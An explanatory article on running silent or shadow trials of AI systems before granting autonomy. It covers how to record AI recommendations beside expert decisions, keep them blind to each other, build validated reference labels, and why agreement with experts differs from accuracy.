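# Building reference labels by comparing AI recommendations with expert decisions before the AI may act

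## What an observer phase is and what it records

An observer phase is a period in which an AI system makes recommendations on live cases but the recommendations have no effect. People still decide the cases, and the organisation records each AI recommendation alongside the person's decision. Hospitals run observer phases for software that reads scans, carmakers for software that steers, and companies for software that answers customers. Organisations usually run them because they expect to make an autonomy decision, which is a decision to let the AI take a defined class of actions without prior human approval, or later to withdraw that permission.

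For the AI to have "no effect", its output must stay out of every place where someone deciding a case might read it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a strict medical version in which the system runs in parallel with ordinary care and its outputs neither enter the medical record nor influence a clinical decision. For AI agents inside companies (programs that carry out tasks through other software), *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) similarly requires the agent to work beside the existing process "without autonomous external effect". According to the paper, the period should reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, prompt injection (text in a case that the AI treats as an instruction) and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. The paper also allows "realistic" cases in place of real ones, but a period that runs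 only on made-up cases falls outside the definition used here.

### Names for the practice, and a confusing one

Medicine alone has at least five names for the observer phase. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists silent trial, silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation, all of which mean putting an AI system into the operational systems it is meant for without affecting patient care. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) adds "shadow inference". Methods vary too, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, describes the phase as not yet standardised. A buyer therefore learns little from a report that a product has "passed a silent trial" without knowing what the hospital recorded and how it scored the result.

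Software engineers mostly call an observer phase shadow mode or shadow deployment. The blog post *Shadow mode deployments*, by nlathia, describes three states for a system that makes decisions. When off, the system only returns a default value. When on, it does its work and other software acts on the answer. In shadow mode, it does all the work and logs every decision, but then returns the default value as if it were off. The ezrules documentation page *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork* describes a variant for a program that applies decision rules to incoming events. The program runs each event through both the current rules and the candidate rules, but returns only the current rules' answer to the caller. This variant compares two sets of rules, so the log need not contain any human judgment.

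In driving, too, the common name is shadow mode. In February 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted a letter from Tesla to the California Department of Motor Vehicles that describes features running in the background of customers' cars without actuating the controls. Tesla could then compare those features with how drivers actually drive. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), on finding scenarios for testing automated cars, also gives the name "passive AD" (automated driving). The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) can run its software in "ghost mode" while the actuator interfaces stay electronically separated. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) cites a paper with "silent testing" in its title.

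In an observer phase, the AI watches and people act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead uses "observer" for the human's role at the highest of its five levels of autonomy, where the agent plans and acts alone. The user at that level can read activity logs but can control the agent only with an emergency off-switch. *The Four Levels of AI Autonomy* (Khurana, 2026) uses "Observer" for an AI at the lowest of its four levels, but that AI reports what it sees to the people in charge, so it is no longer silent once they read its reports before deciding.

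### Four neighbouring designs

A benchmark test runs the AI on a fixed set of cases with answers already recorded. It is easy to repeat, and every developer can take the same test. But it leaves out the live feed, where data may arrive late or in the wrong format. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a kidney-ultrasound model that did well on held-out images but fell to chance level on live ones, largely because the new image files came in a different format.

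A replay, which engineers call a backtest, runs the AI on an organisation's own past cases. It also costs little, and the outcomes are often already known. But it covers only a fixed period, and the ezrules page gives examples of what a good backtest can miss: a field that now arrives as text instead of a number, a spike in traffic, or a new product with its own pattern. A replay is also less reliable when the stored file has changed since the decision, because the AI may then read something that the person deciding could not have known. The ezrules page recommends running a replay first, to rule out obviously bad ideas, and then a shadow run on current traffic. *AI as an intervention* likewise recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use old records to estimate the results of a different way of deciding.

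In an advisory phase, the AI still takes no action, but people see its recommendation before they decide. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, has a "recommend" level at which a human decides and carries out every consequential external action. It notes that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the agent executes nothing. Once a clerk has read "refuse" on the screen, the clerk's decision is no longer independent evidence of whether the claim deserved refusal. A blind comparison, in which neither the expert nor the AI has seen the other's answer, is therefore possible in an observer phase but not in an advisory phase.

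A randomised trial assigns cases, or the people handling them, by chance to work with or without the AI and compares the results. Only this kind of design gives direct evidence that using the AI improves results, because the AI changes nothing during an observer phase. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent evaluation can test whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical, while an interventional study tests whether showing the output changes what clinicians do and what happens to patients. Silent deployment also cannot directly establish that pathologists' workload or reporting time would fall, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*.

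Medicine has reporting guidelines for the later designs. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* lists DECIDE-AI for early live evaluation, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites an earlier review's finding that no formal guidance exists for silent evaluation.

### What one record holds

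An imaginary firm sells household goods online, and its clerks decide refund claims. For some weeks, an AI shadows them. One customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and attaches a photograph. A usable record of that claim contains five items.

- The inputs as they stood at decision time: the message, the photograph, the order history, the refund policy then in force. If the warehouse inspects the kettle two weeks later, its finding belongs in another field with its own date. Otherwise a reviewer will hold the clerk and the AI to something neither of them could know.
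- The AI's recommendation, frozen, with its confidence, the model version and the time. "Frozen" means that nobody edits or recomputes it afterwards. The version matters because a new model may answer the same claim differently. The ezrules program clears its running statistics whenever someone deploys a new version of a rule, on the ground that results from the old one reveal nothing useful about the new.
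- The operational decision, which is the decision a person made in the ordinary course of work, before anyone checked it. The clerk's name and the time go with it.
- Any later review: who looked at the claim again, what they could see when they did, and what they answered.
- Any outcome, such as the warehouse finding or a successful appeal by the customer.

The last two fields will be empty in many records, and the gaps are rarely random. If the firm inspects only the goods it has refunded, it never learns the condition of a kettle when it refused the refund. Labels that exist only for some cases, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes could be observed, are called selective labels.

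The log also needs a row for every claim on which the AI failed to answer. In ezrules, an error during a shadow evaluation produces no alarm and no stored result, so a fault that affects only one kind of event shows up as slightly fewer results. The remedy on the ezrules page is to compare the number of results with the total number of events. For the refund firm, 1,000 claims should produce 1,000 rows, some of which might read "no recommendation".

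A refund claim is easy to record because it is a single decision. Driving is harder to record because each action affects what happens next. If the AI would have braked and the driver did not, a second later the sensors show the road from a car that never slowed down, and other drivers have reacted to that car. From then on, the log no longer shows the situation that the AI's choice would have produced. *A Needle in a Haystack* describes this as an open loop and presents one way to close it, which is to simulate the AI's version of the drive alongside the real one. The same problem arises with an AI agent that would have sent an email and then acted on the reply, but offices often have no simulator.

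### Why the log is not yet a labelled dataset

After 1,000 claims the firm can count how often the AI and its clerks would have done the same thing.

| | Human pays | Human refuses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI would pay | 820 | 60 | 880 |
| AI would refuse | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. The table does not record what each customer was owed, and this cannot be worked out from the counts. According to the ezrules page, shadow results come without labels, and they show how far a candidate rule departs from current practice but not which of the two is right.

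People have to add the labels, because the log alone doesn't establish whether each decision was correct. nlathia's team ran text classifiers in shadow mode to learn whether they could be trusted to trigger automatic replies to customers. The system sampled the logged decisions and created a task for a person to check each one by hand. Within days the team had figures for precision (the share of the messages the classifier picked out that it was right to pick) and recall (the share of the messages it should have picked out that it did pick out).

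*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a procedure without that step. The human decides blind to the AI's answer, which is sound. The procedure then labels every disagreement "Human-Required" and computes

α = (total tasks − Human-Required tasks) / total tasks.

The system goes live if α meets a target and is re-engineered if it doesn't. For the refund claims, α is (1,000 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.90, which is the agreement rate. A disagreement lowers α by the same amount whether the AI or the clerk was right. The label "Human-Required" shows only that their answers differed, but using it in the formula assumes that the task needs a human.

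The kettle claim shows the difference between four terms. The clerk's refusal of the claim is the operational decision. A second reviewer, working from the same file without knowing the clerk's answer, would pay. Because the two differ, the claim goes to adjudication, a further review that settles which answer is recorded, and the adjudicator decides for payment. That decision is a validated judgment, meaning a human judgment that has passed a stated check, such as independent second review, adjudication or comparison with an outcome. The firm enters "pay" as the reference label, the answer recorded as correct for the case and used to score both the AI and people. Ground truth is the answer that is in fact correct, where there is one. If the customer dropped the kettle in the kitchen, the firm owed nothing, and the reference label is wrong despite two reviews. For a goodwill refund that the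 policy leaves to the clerk's discretion, there may be no ground truth.

In everyday usage, the last two terms are interchangeable. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a reference standard "known as" the ground truth and lists quite different ways to establish one: consensus among expert pathologists, additional laboratory tests, or later outcomes where these are available. Lu and colleagues write that analyzing a model's errors may reveal "incorrect ground truth", though in the stricter vocabulary only a label can be incorrect. In their own project on aneurysms of the aorta, the body's main artery, annotators had outlined the vessel by hand on scans. The team later found that some outlines were missing sections of the aorta, and fixing them added three months to the project.

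An organisation can also use a judgment as a label without checking it first. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction, so a treatment decision became the reference label. The refund firm could similarly copy its clerks' answers into the label column. The clerks would then automatically score 100 per cent, and all 100 disagreements would count as errors by the AI.

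With reference labels from a better source, the firm can distinguish two kinds of error. A false payment is a decision to pay a claim whose reference label is "refuse", and a false refusal is a decision to refuse a claim whose reference label is "pay". Both the clerks and the AI can make these errors, but a clerk's false payment has already cost the firm money, while the AI's would have done so if the AI had been deciding claims. Each of the 60 claims that only the AI would pay is either a false payment by the AI or a false refusal by the clerk. Each of the 40 that only the clerk paid is either a false refusal by the AI or a false payment by the clerk.

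## Keeping the AI's recommendation and the expert's decision independent

A disagreement between a refund clerk and the AI is informative only if the clerk answered without knowing what the AI would do. The clerk can also influence the AI, if the AI reads a file that already contains traces of the clerk's decision. Hiding each answer from the other side prevents both problems, but the clerk and the AI can still make related errors, since a doctored photograph can fool both.

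### Running the comparison

The organisation first fixes the question and the answers that the AI and the expert may give. If the AI can only pay or refuse, but clerks can also offer half the price or ask for a second photograph, somebody will later have to decide whether "ask for a photograph" matches "refuse", and will see both answers while deciding. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), clinicians judged the output of TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients to clinical trials, by labelling patients as recommended, eligible but not recommended, or ineligible. The second label covers patients who appear to meet a trial's formal criteria but for whom the trial is inadvisable or a low priority. If the clinicians could only have answered yes or no, one might have answered about eligibility and another about advisability.

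The choice of cases needs the same care. In one part of that evaluation, clinicians reviewed up to ten of the trials TrialGPT ranked highest for each patient. Their answers can show how many of its recommendations were sound, but not which suitable trials it missed. For a group of cancer patients, clinicians instead reviewed all nine trials in a portfolio, so the AI's ranking did not affect which trials they saw.

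Next, the developers freeze the model. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, includes a frozen system in its definition of a silent trial. If the developers adjust the model halfway through and rerun it on the cases that prompted the change, they will be testing it on cases whose answers they already knew.

The AI and the expert should also work from the same information, as it stood at the same moment. This is difficult because people keep adding to records after the event. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe a system at Stanford that runs prediction models inside a hospital's electronic records. They warn against test sets that leave out patients for a reason nobody could have known when the model made its prediction. They also warn that the research archive can show data as available at that moment when the live system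 could not yet retrieve them. The refund firm would make the first mistake if it dropped every claim that a customer later withdrew, since nobody can identify those claims on the day they arrive.

Leakage can also occur through people. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital tested a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery. They could type in a question only after finalising their own decision. This kept the decision independent of the chatbot, but they could still have worded the question to include only the facts that supported their decision. *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, a protocol for testing an AI on eye diseases, guards against this with blinding. The assessors who set the reference answer do not see the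 AI's output, and the researchers who enter data into the AI during the silent phase do not know the reference answer.

Sometimes the expert and the AI can't have the same information. A doctor sees how a patient walks into the room, and a clerk may have spoken to the customer by telephone. The firm can then record what only the human knew, or ask a second clerk to judge using only the file the AI saw. The second clerk's answer allows a fairer comparison with the AI's recommendation, but it isn't the decision the firm acts on.

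The system should store its recommendation before the human decides, or at least before anyone could feed the human's decision into the system. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance on gradually giving automated software workflows more autonomy, warns against reconstructing predictions from logs later. The time recorded with the recommendation also shows whether it would have arrived early enough to be useful.

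The organisation hides the AI's recommendation from everyone who contributes a judgment, including any supervisor or second reviewer, whose answer may become the reference label. In the kidney-ultrasound trial, Kwong and colleagues had a separate research team record the model's predictions while the clinical team managed patients as usual.

The final step is to match the records. At Stanford, a scheduled program looks up each stored prediction and attaches the outcome once it exists. Later corrections need more caution. GitHub recommends recording who or what made each one, whether it was made by hand or automatically, and whether the source is trusted. Otherwise, another program's change may be labeled as an expert's opinion.

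### Comparing answers written in prose

A program can compare fixed answers such as "pay" and "refuse", but a person has to judge whether free-text answers agree. In the Singapore study, participants judged whether the chatbot's advice agreed with decisions they had made with the attending physician. The decisions were independent of the chatbot, but the participants' judgment of agreement was not. A third person is a better judge, as long as they can't tell which answer came from the AI. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical language models, warns that writing style can reveal which answer is the AI's and suggests asking evaluators whether they could tell.

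Rewriting the answers to disguise their source can remove the style, but it may also alter the content. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), raters compared disguised notes with the originals in 30 cases. They flagged one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes to existing information in the AI's notes, and none in the doctors' notes. The numbers are small, but if rewriting altered the content of only one side's notes, it would distort the comparison it was meant to protect.

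*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* tested whether senior radiologists could tell if a first reading of a newborn's brain ultrasound came from the AI or a junior colleague. They were right in 407 cases, wrong in 378 and unsure in 734, which is close to what guessing would produce. But they then made their own diagnosis with that first reading in front of them, so their diagnosis was not independent of it, even though they didn't know who had written it.

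### What hiding the output revealed about the kidney model

Kwong and colleagues built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model gives each kidney a score. They evaluated it mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney scores higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The first silent trial, from August to December 2020, covered 136 obstructed and 387 unobstructed kidneys, which form 52,632 pairs of one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney.

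The model's AUC was 0.90 on a held-out fifth of the original images but 0.50 on the live images. At its chosen threshold, it classed every kidney in the live images as obstructed. It therefore caught all the obstructed kidneys (100 per cent sensitivity) but cleared none of the unobstructed ones (zero specificity).

| Version of the model | Test images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
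| Original | Held-out originals | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image format also matched | First silent trial | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Retrained on both earlier sets | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, obstruction occurred more often on the right side, and the images looked different. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The training images were jpeg files and the live ones were png files, and running both through the same processing steps did not remove the difference. When the team also saved the live images as jpegs and read them back in, the AUC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side in the model. In the abstract, the team attributes the recovery to correcting all three shifts,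 but by these figures nearly all of it came from matching the file format.

The team had found that repair by experimenting on the first silent trial's images, so the AUC of 0.85 could have been too high. They therefore retrained the model on the original and first-trial images together and tested it on a second silent trial of 711 kidneys, where its AUC was 0.91. At the chosen threshold, it would still have wrongly flagged 46 per cent of unobstructed kidneys, which the AUC alone does not show.

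Blinding protected the children from a model that classified every kidney as obstructed. It also protected the label, which was whether the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions and operated on some children because of them, those operations would have counted as evidence that the model was right.

Other live runs have produced smaller falls. Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, and all 12 had a lower AUC than on past records. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for haemoglobin and from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the decision to deploy on silent-trial figures where possible. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital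 in London. It predicts whether a child's stay will be short or long, and its accuracy was 0.88 on test cases and 0.776 over six months and 1,052 live admissions. They describe the live results as consistent with the test set, although errors rose from 12 to about 22 in every 100 patients. They compared the model with six clinicians on 50 test patients, so the live results don't show whether a clinician would have predicted better.

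### What published silent trials leave out

These three projects reported more than most. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. *STEP* adds that the 75 evaluations came from 16 countries. The evaluations overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer reported checking the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth established where the system was running, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little about how staff and other affected people dealt with the system.

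Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announced the review's publication in *Nature Health*. In it, corresponding author Lana Tikhomirov criticises some trials for using measures that were not clinically useful and others for not detailing how the model performed in a clinical setting. Her co-author Melissa McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory when hospitals adopt AI. Such a rule would achieve little if a hospital could satisfy it by reporting an AUC without saying who made the labels or what they had seen.

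Calling a trial silent also doesn't establish whether the people who later judged the cases saw the AI's output. Reports of related studies are often unclear about blinding too. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* examined 142 studies in which people rated the answers of medical language models. Only 41 reported blinding the raters to whether an answer came from a person or a machine, while 20 used unblinded raters and 80 did not report whether the raters were blinded.

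### How a visible recommendation changes the label

Seeing an AI's recommendation before deciding can bias an expert in two ways. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measured how such influence affects expert labels. They asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them third- or fourth-year medical students, to mark every medical concept in hospital notes and match each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000.

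In the first stage, participants chose the words to mark before seeing any recommendations. Levy and colleagues randomly assigned them to receive no recommendations, a list of ten recommended entries, or a weakened list from which the correct entry had been removed in a quarter of the less obvious cases. The lists cut the median time per label from six seconds to three. The median participant with the ordinary list found and correctly labelled 80 per cent of the concepts, compared with 76 per cent without a list, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants generally searched further when the list looked poor. But on the concepts whose correct entry had been removed, the group with the weakened list succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 76 per cent for the other groups. They had come to expect the correct entry to be in the list and often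 chose a similar one instead.

The second stage pre-filled some annotations completely, so participants could accept each one with a single click. When a pre-filled label was wrong, the median participant accepted it unchanged 17 per cent of the time. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software proposed "persistence" in the sense of mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. One person accepted 8 per cent of the wrong labels and another 58 per cent, and neither rate corresponded to how well they had done the task in the first stage. Flagging low-confidence labels made no noticeable difference.

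Participants also searched less carefully for concepts the software had missed. Those with suggestions marked a median of 58 per cent of the concepts it had not pre-filled, compared with 74 per cent for those without suggestions. Yet everyone asked in the exit survey believed the suggestions had made the remaining concepts easier to mark. An organisation therefore can't rule out this effect by asking its reviewers whether the AI influenced them.

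The experiment had only three to seven people in each group, and their carelessness could not harm a patient. Levy and colleagues also caution that the dynamic may differ for yes-or-no decisions. Still, the missed concepts are a serious problem for reference labels. If reviewers miss the same things as the AI, the labels will omit them, and a model later trained on those labels will learn the same omissions.

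### Whether an approval click counts as a judgment

An "approve" button makes labels easy to collect, but the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, as do the physicians who check an AI's prescribing in Utah. Approval shows that the reviewer did not object, but not what they would have answered alone. In the annotation study, some of the fastest participants accepted suggestions in less than a second.

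Suppose the refund AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and blind clerks are also wrong on 100, with the two sets of errors unrelated. We would expect 180 disagreements for an adjudicator to examine and only ten claims on which both are wrong. If the clerks instead see the recommendation, approve it whenever it is right and approve 17 of the 100 wrong ones, as the median annotator did, agreement rises from 82 to 91.7 per cent. The clerks make fewer errors, but the adjudicator now misses 17 of the AI's errors instead of about ten. With a clerk who approves 58 of the wrong recommendations, agreement is 95.8 per cent and the adjudicator misses 58 of the AI's 100 errors.

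Assisted labels can therefore be more accurate on average and still be worse for scoring the AI that assisted. Their accuracy is the best argument for showing the recommendation when the aim is something other than scoring the AI. If the firm only wants good refund decisions, it should care about how well the clerk and the AI perform together. Expert time is expensive, and in a silent phase, when the recommendation is hidden, experts work without any help from the tool. A silent phase is also unrealistic if clerks will eventually work with the recommendation on screen.

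The simplest way to show experts the AI's recommendation and still get their independent judgment is to lock their first answer, reveal the recommendation, and store any revised answer separately. The first answer serves as the independent judgment, and the revision shows the AI's influence. The TrialGPT evaluation instead collected three separate annotations for each of 900 patient-trial pairs: one from a clinician who had not seen the AI's output, one made with its assistance and one made without. Levy and colleagues suggest planting some wrong recommendations and alerting reviewers who accept them. The firm could also use the planted errors to estimate how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations, though on live claims it would have to catch those errors before anyone acted on them.

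Another compromise is to hide the output at random. *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020) hid the results of an AI that detects bleeding in the brain from radiologists with a probability of 50 per cent. The scans with hidden results can supply independent readings, while the others show the effect of assistance. However, a missing result must not hint at what the AI found. If the screen flags only suspected bleeds, the AI may have cleared an unflagged scan or never analysed it, or the trial may have hidden the result. If the screen also marks negative results, a blank means only that no result is available.

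Hiding only some of the AI's results is riskier. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 259 clinicians' decisions when they worked alone, saw every AI prediction, or saw a selection that left out all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but made clinicians miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). Even though the filter removed every wrong prediction, which no real system does, the clinicians' judgments still differed from what they would have been without AI.

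### Ethics review and consent

Because a silent trial leaves care unchanged, hospitals often treat it as quality improvement rather than research on people. Stanford's research ethics committee approved the use of archived records to train models, while the live data was covered by the hospital's operational work on quality improvement. The research quality office at Singapore General Hospital decided, for similar reasons, that the chatbot study didn't need ethics approval. That reasoning is weaker when staff read the AI's answer just after deciding, because a nurse who sees that it differs from her decision may reopen the case.

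Low risk does not settle whether a trial needs consent. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* analysed 114 trials with available consent documents and rated 62 of them low-risk, so many teams running low-risk trials had asked for consent anyway. Privacy also needs more attention in a silent trial than in a study of old records, because the trial must keep a way to link each recommendation to the same patient's later outcome. The most common ethical route for early AI studies, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, is to use existing records with identities removed. Stanford keeps the data inside its own network, and a refund firm could store the linking key separately from the review file.

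Kwong and colleagues surveyed families about AI after clinic visits. Of the 44 who answered, 68 per cent supported its use in their care. Those who objected worried about losing contact with the doctor or said they knew too little about AI. The survey asked about an AI that would help with treatment, so it can't be taken as permission to run one silently on a child's scans, which families may find more or less acceptable.

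The log shows how often each named clerk departed from the AI and, after review, how often each was wrong, so a manager could use it to rank their performance. Clerks who expect that may start guessing what the AI would recommend, and the firm would lose the independence it hid the screen to protect. The firm should tell clerks before recording starts what it will keep and who can see it, rule out disciplinary use, and replace names with codes in the files that reviewers read. Some clerks will still work more carefully than usual because they know about the recording, so the log may overstate their usual accuracy.

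The firm or hospital also needs a rule for hidden recommendations that point to serious harm. Passing every alarm to the treating team would end the blinding, and the first kidney model would have raised an alarm for every child. An independent clinician could instead check urgent outputs and tell the team only about dangers the clinician can confirm. The firm or hospital should mark those cases in the log and count them separately, since dropping them would remove some of the AI's most valuable catches from its score.

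## Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

In the refund firm's log, the AI and the clerks gave the same answer on 900 of 1,000 claims. If the clerks are always right, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, its accuracy could be higher or lower. For example, if the clerks are right on 900 claims, the AI could be right on all 1,000, provided it disagrees with the clerks only on the claims they got wrong. It could also be right on only 800, if it disagrees only on claims the clerks got right and repeats all 100 of their errors.

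### Agreement that takes no skill

A program that paid every claim without reading it would agree with the clerks 86 per cent of the time, because they paid 860 of the 1,000 claims. The AI's 90 per cent is only four points higher. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the AI and the clerks kept their overall rates of paying and refusing but gave their answers at random. The AI pays 88 per cent of claims and the clerks pay 86 per cent, so pₑ = 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.7736. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.7736) / (1 − 0.7736), or about 0.56. The program that always pays has a kappa of zero.

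Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer dominates, because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges. Two judges with unrelated errors, each right on 90 per cent of claims whether or not the claim deserves refusal, will agree 82 per cent of the time. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the claims deserve refusal but 0.25 if only one in 20 does, even though their accuracy is the same. On the common scale used in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 0.64 counts as "good" and 0.25 as "fair".

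The firm can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting agreement separately for each answer. The AI and the clerks issued 260 refusals between them, of which 160 (62 per cent) matched. For payments, the figure is 94 per cent. If the firm mainly worries about wrongful refusals, the 90 per cent average is misleading because agreement is weaker on the claims it cares about.

### When the human answers contain errors

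Correcting for chance does nothing about the clerks' mistakes. Suppose a clerk is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, their errors are unrelated, and the only answers are "pay" and "refuse". They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give:

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

With clerks who are right 90 per cent of the time, three possible AIs would score as follows.

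| AI | Right | Agrees with clerks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes a few errors, unrelated to the clerks' | 95% | 86% |
| Copies every answer, including the errors | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate AI gets the highest agreement. The formula also implies that agreement can't exceed the clerks' accuracy if the errors are unrelated. If the firm knew its clerks were right 90 per cent of the time and measured 97 per cent agreement, it would have good reason to suspect that the AI and the clerks were making the same mistakes.

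A model trained on the same clerks' past decisions tends towards the bottom row, because training rewards it for reproducing those decisions, right or wrong. It can't learn random errors, such as a clerk pressing the wrong button at the end of a long shift, because they follow no pattern. But if clerks habitually refuse claims with dark photographs, the model can learn to do so too. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) notes that an automated system can mirror even lawyers' biased judgments if those judgments depend systematically on the content of the documents.

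Suppose that 60 of the clerks' 100 errors come from such habits and 40 are random slips. A model that learned the habits and made no other errors would be more accurate than the clerks, with 940 claims right, and would agree with them on 960. A firm that ranked systems by agreement would prefer this model to a perfect AI, which would agree with the clerks on only 900. Testing the model on past claims kept out of its training wouldn't reveal the problem, because clerks with the same habits decided those claims too.

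### Comparing the AI with a second expert

Since experts disagree with each other, a fairer test is whether the AI agrees with an expert as often as another expert does. Two such clerks agree 82 per cent of the time, and the 95-per-cent-accurate AI agrees with a clerk 86 per cent of the time, so this test correctly rates the AI above a second clerk. Essay scoring and legal document review have used this benchmark for years.

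#### Essay scoring

Essay marks lie on a scale, so a difference of one mark matters less than a difference of three. Researchers therefore mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays to which the machine gave mark i and the person gave mark j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect by chance. A one-mark difference counts as 1, a two-mark difference as 4 and a three-mark difference as 9.

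Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, set out the best-known criteria in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). A later paper by their colleagues, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and others, 2023), summarises the thresholds now widely used. The weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, where machine scores account for roughly half the variation in human scores. Weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be less than 0.10 below that between two human scorers. The average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

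Each criterion can detect a problem that the others miss. If two human raters reach a weighted kappa of 0.85 with each other, a machine at 0.72 meets the first threshold but fails the second. A machine at 0.55 is close to raters who reach only 0.60, but it fails the first. Comparing averages detects a machine that ranks essays well but scores them all too high. Williamson and colleagues also ask for evidence beyond agreement, such as how scores relate to independent measures and how they affect different groups of test takers. Their specific guidelines cover machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so meeting them was not meant to show that a machine could score alone.

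Publicity about essay scoring has sometimes presented agreement as accuracy. Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, quotes a 2012 University of Akron press release announcing that software and human graders had achieved "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Such comparisons used marks given by people as the standard, so they measured how closely the software agreed with human graders.

Human error also limits how well a machine can appear to do. ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* discusses this problem for an Australian school test. One response is to compare the machine with the average mark that many raters would give an essay, which testing specialists call the "true score". Casabianca and colleagues study a measure that does this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It equals 1 when the machine predicts true scores perfectly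 and 0 when the machine does no better than giving every essay the average mark. They mention an item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. However, a true score is still an average of human opinions, so if every rater overvalues long essays, averaging more raters won't remove that bias.

A machine can agree with a human rater more closely than a second human does without having better judgment. In the ETS study, two human raters' scores on a picture-description item had a correlation of 0.82, while the published figures imply that the machine's correlation with a single rater was about 0.90. A second rater adds random errors of their own, while software is usually consistent. The machine's higher correlation may therefore mean that it makes fewer random errors, and it does not show whether the machine has also learned the raters' shared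 mistakes.

#### What language models changed in essay scoring

Older scoring programs learned from essays that people had already marked. A teacher can now get marks at once by giving instructions to a general-purpose language model, but agreement with human markers has not become more dependable. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. The studies most often used GPT-4, so the range partly reflects older models.

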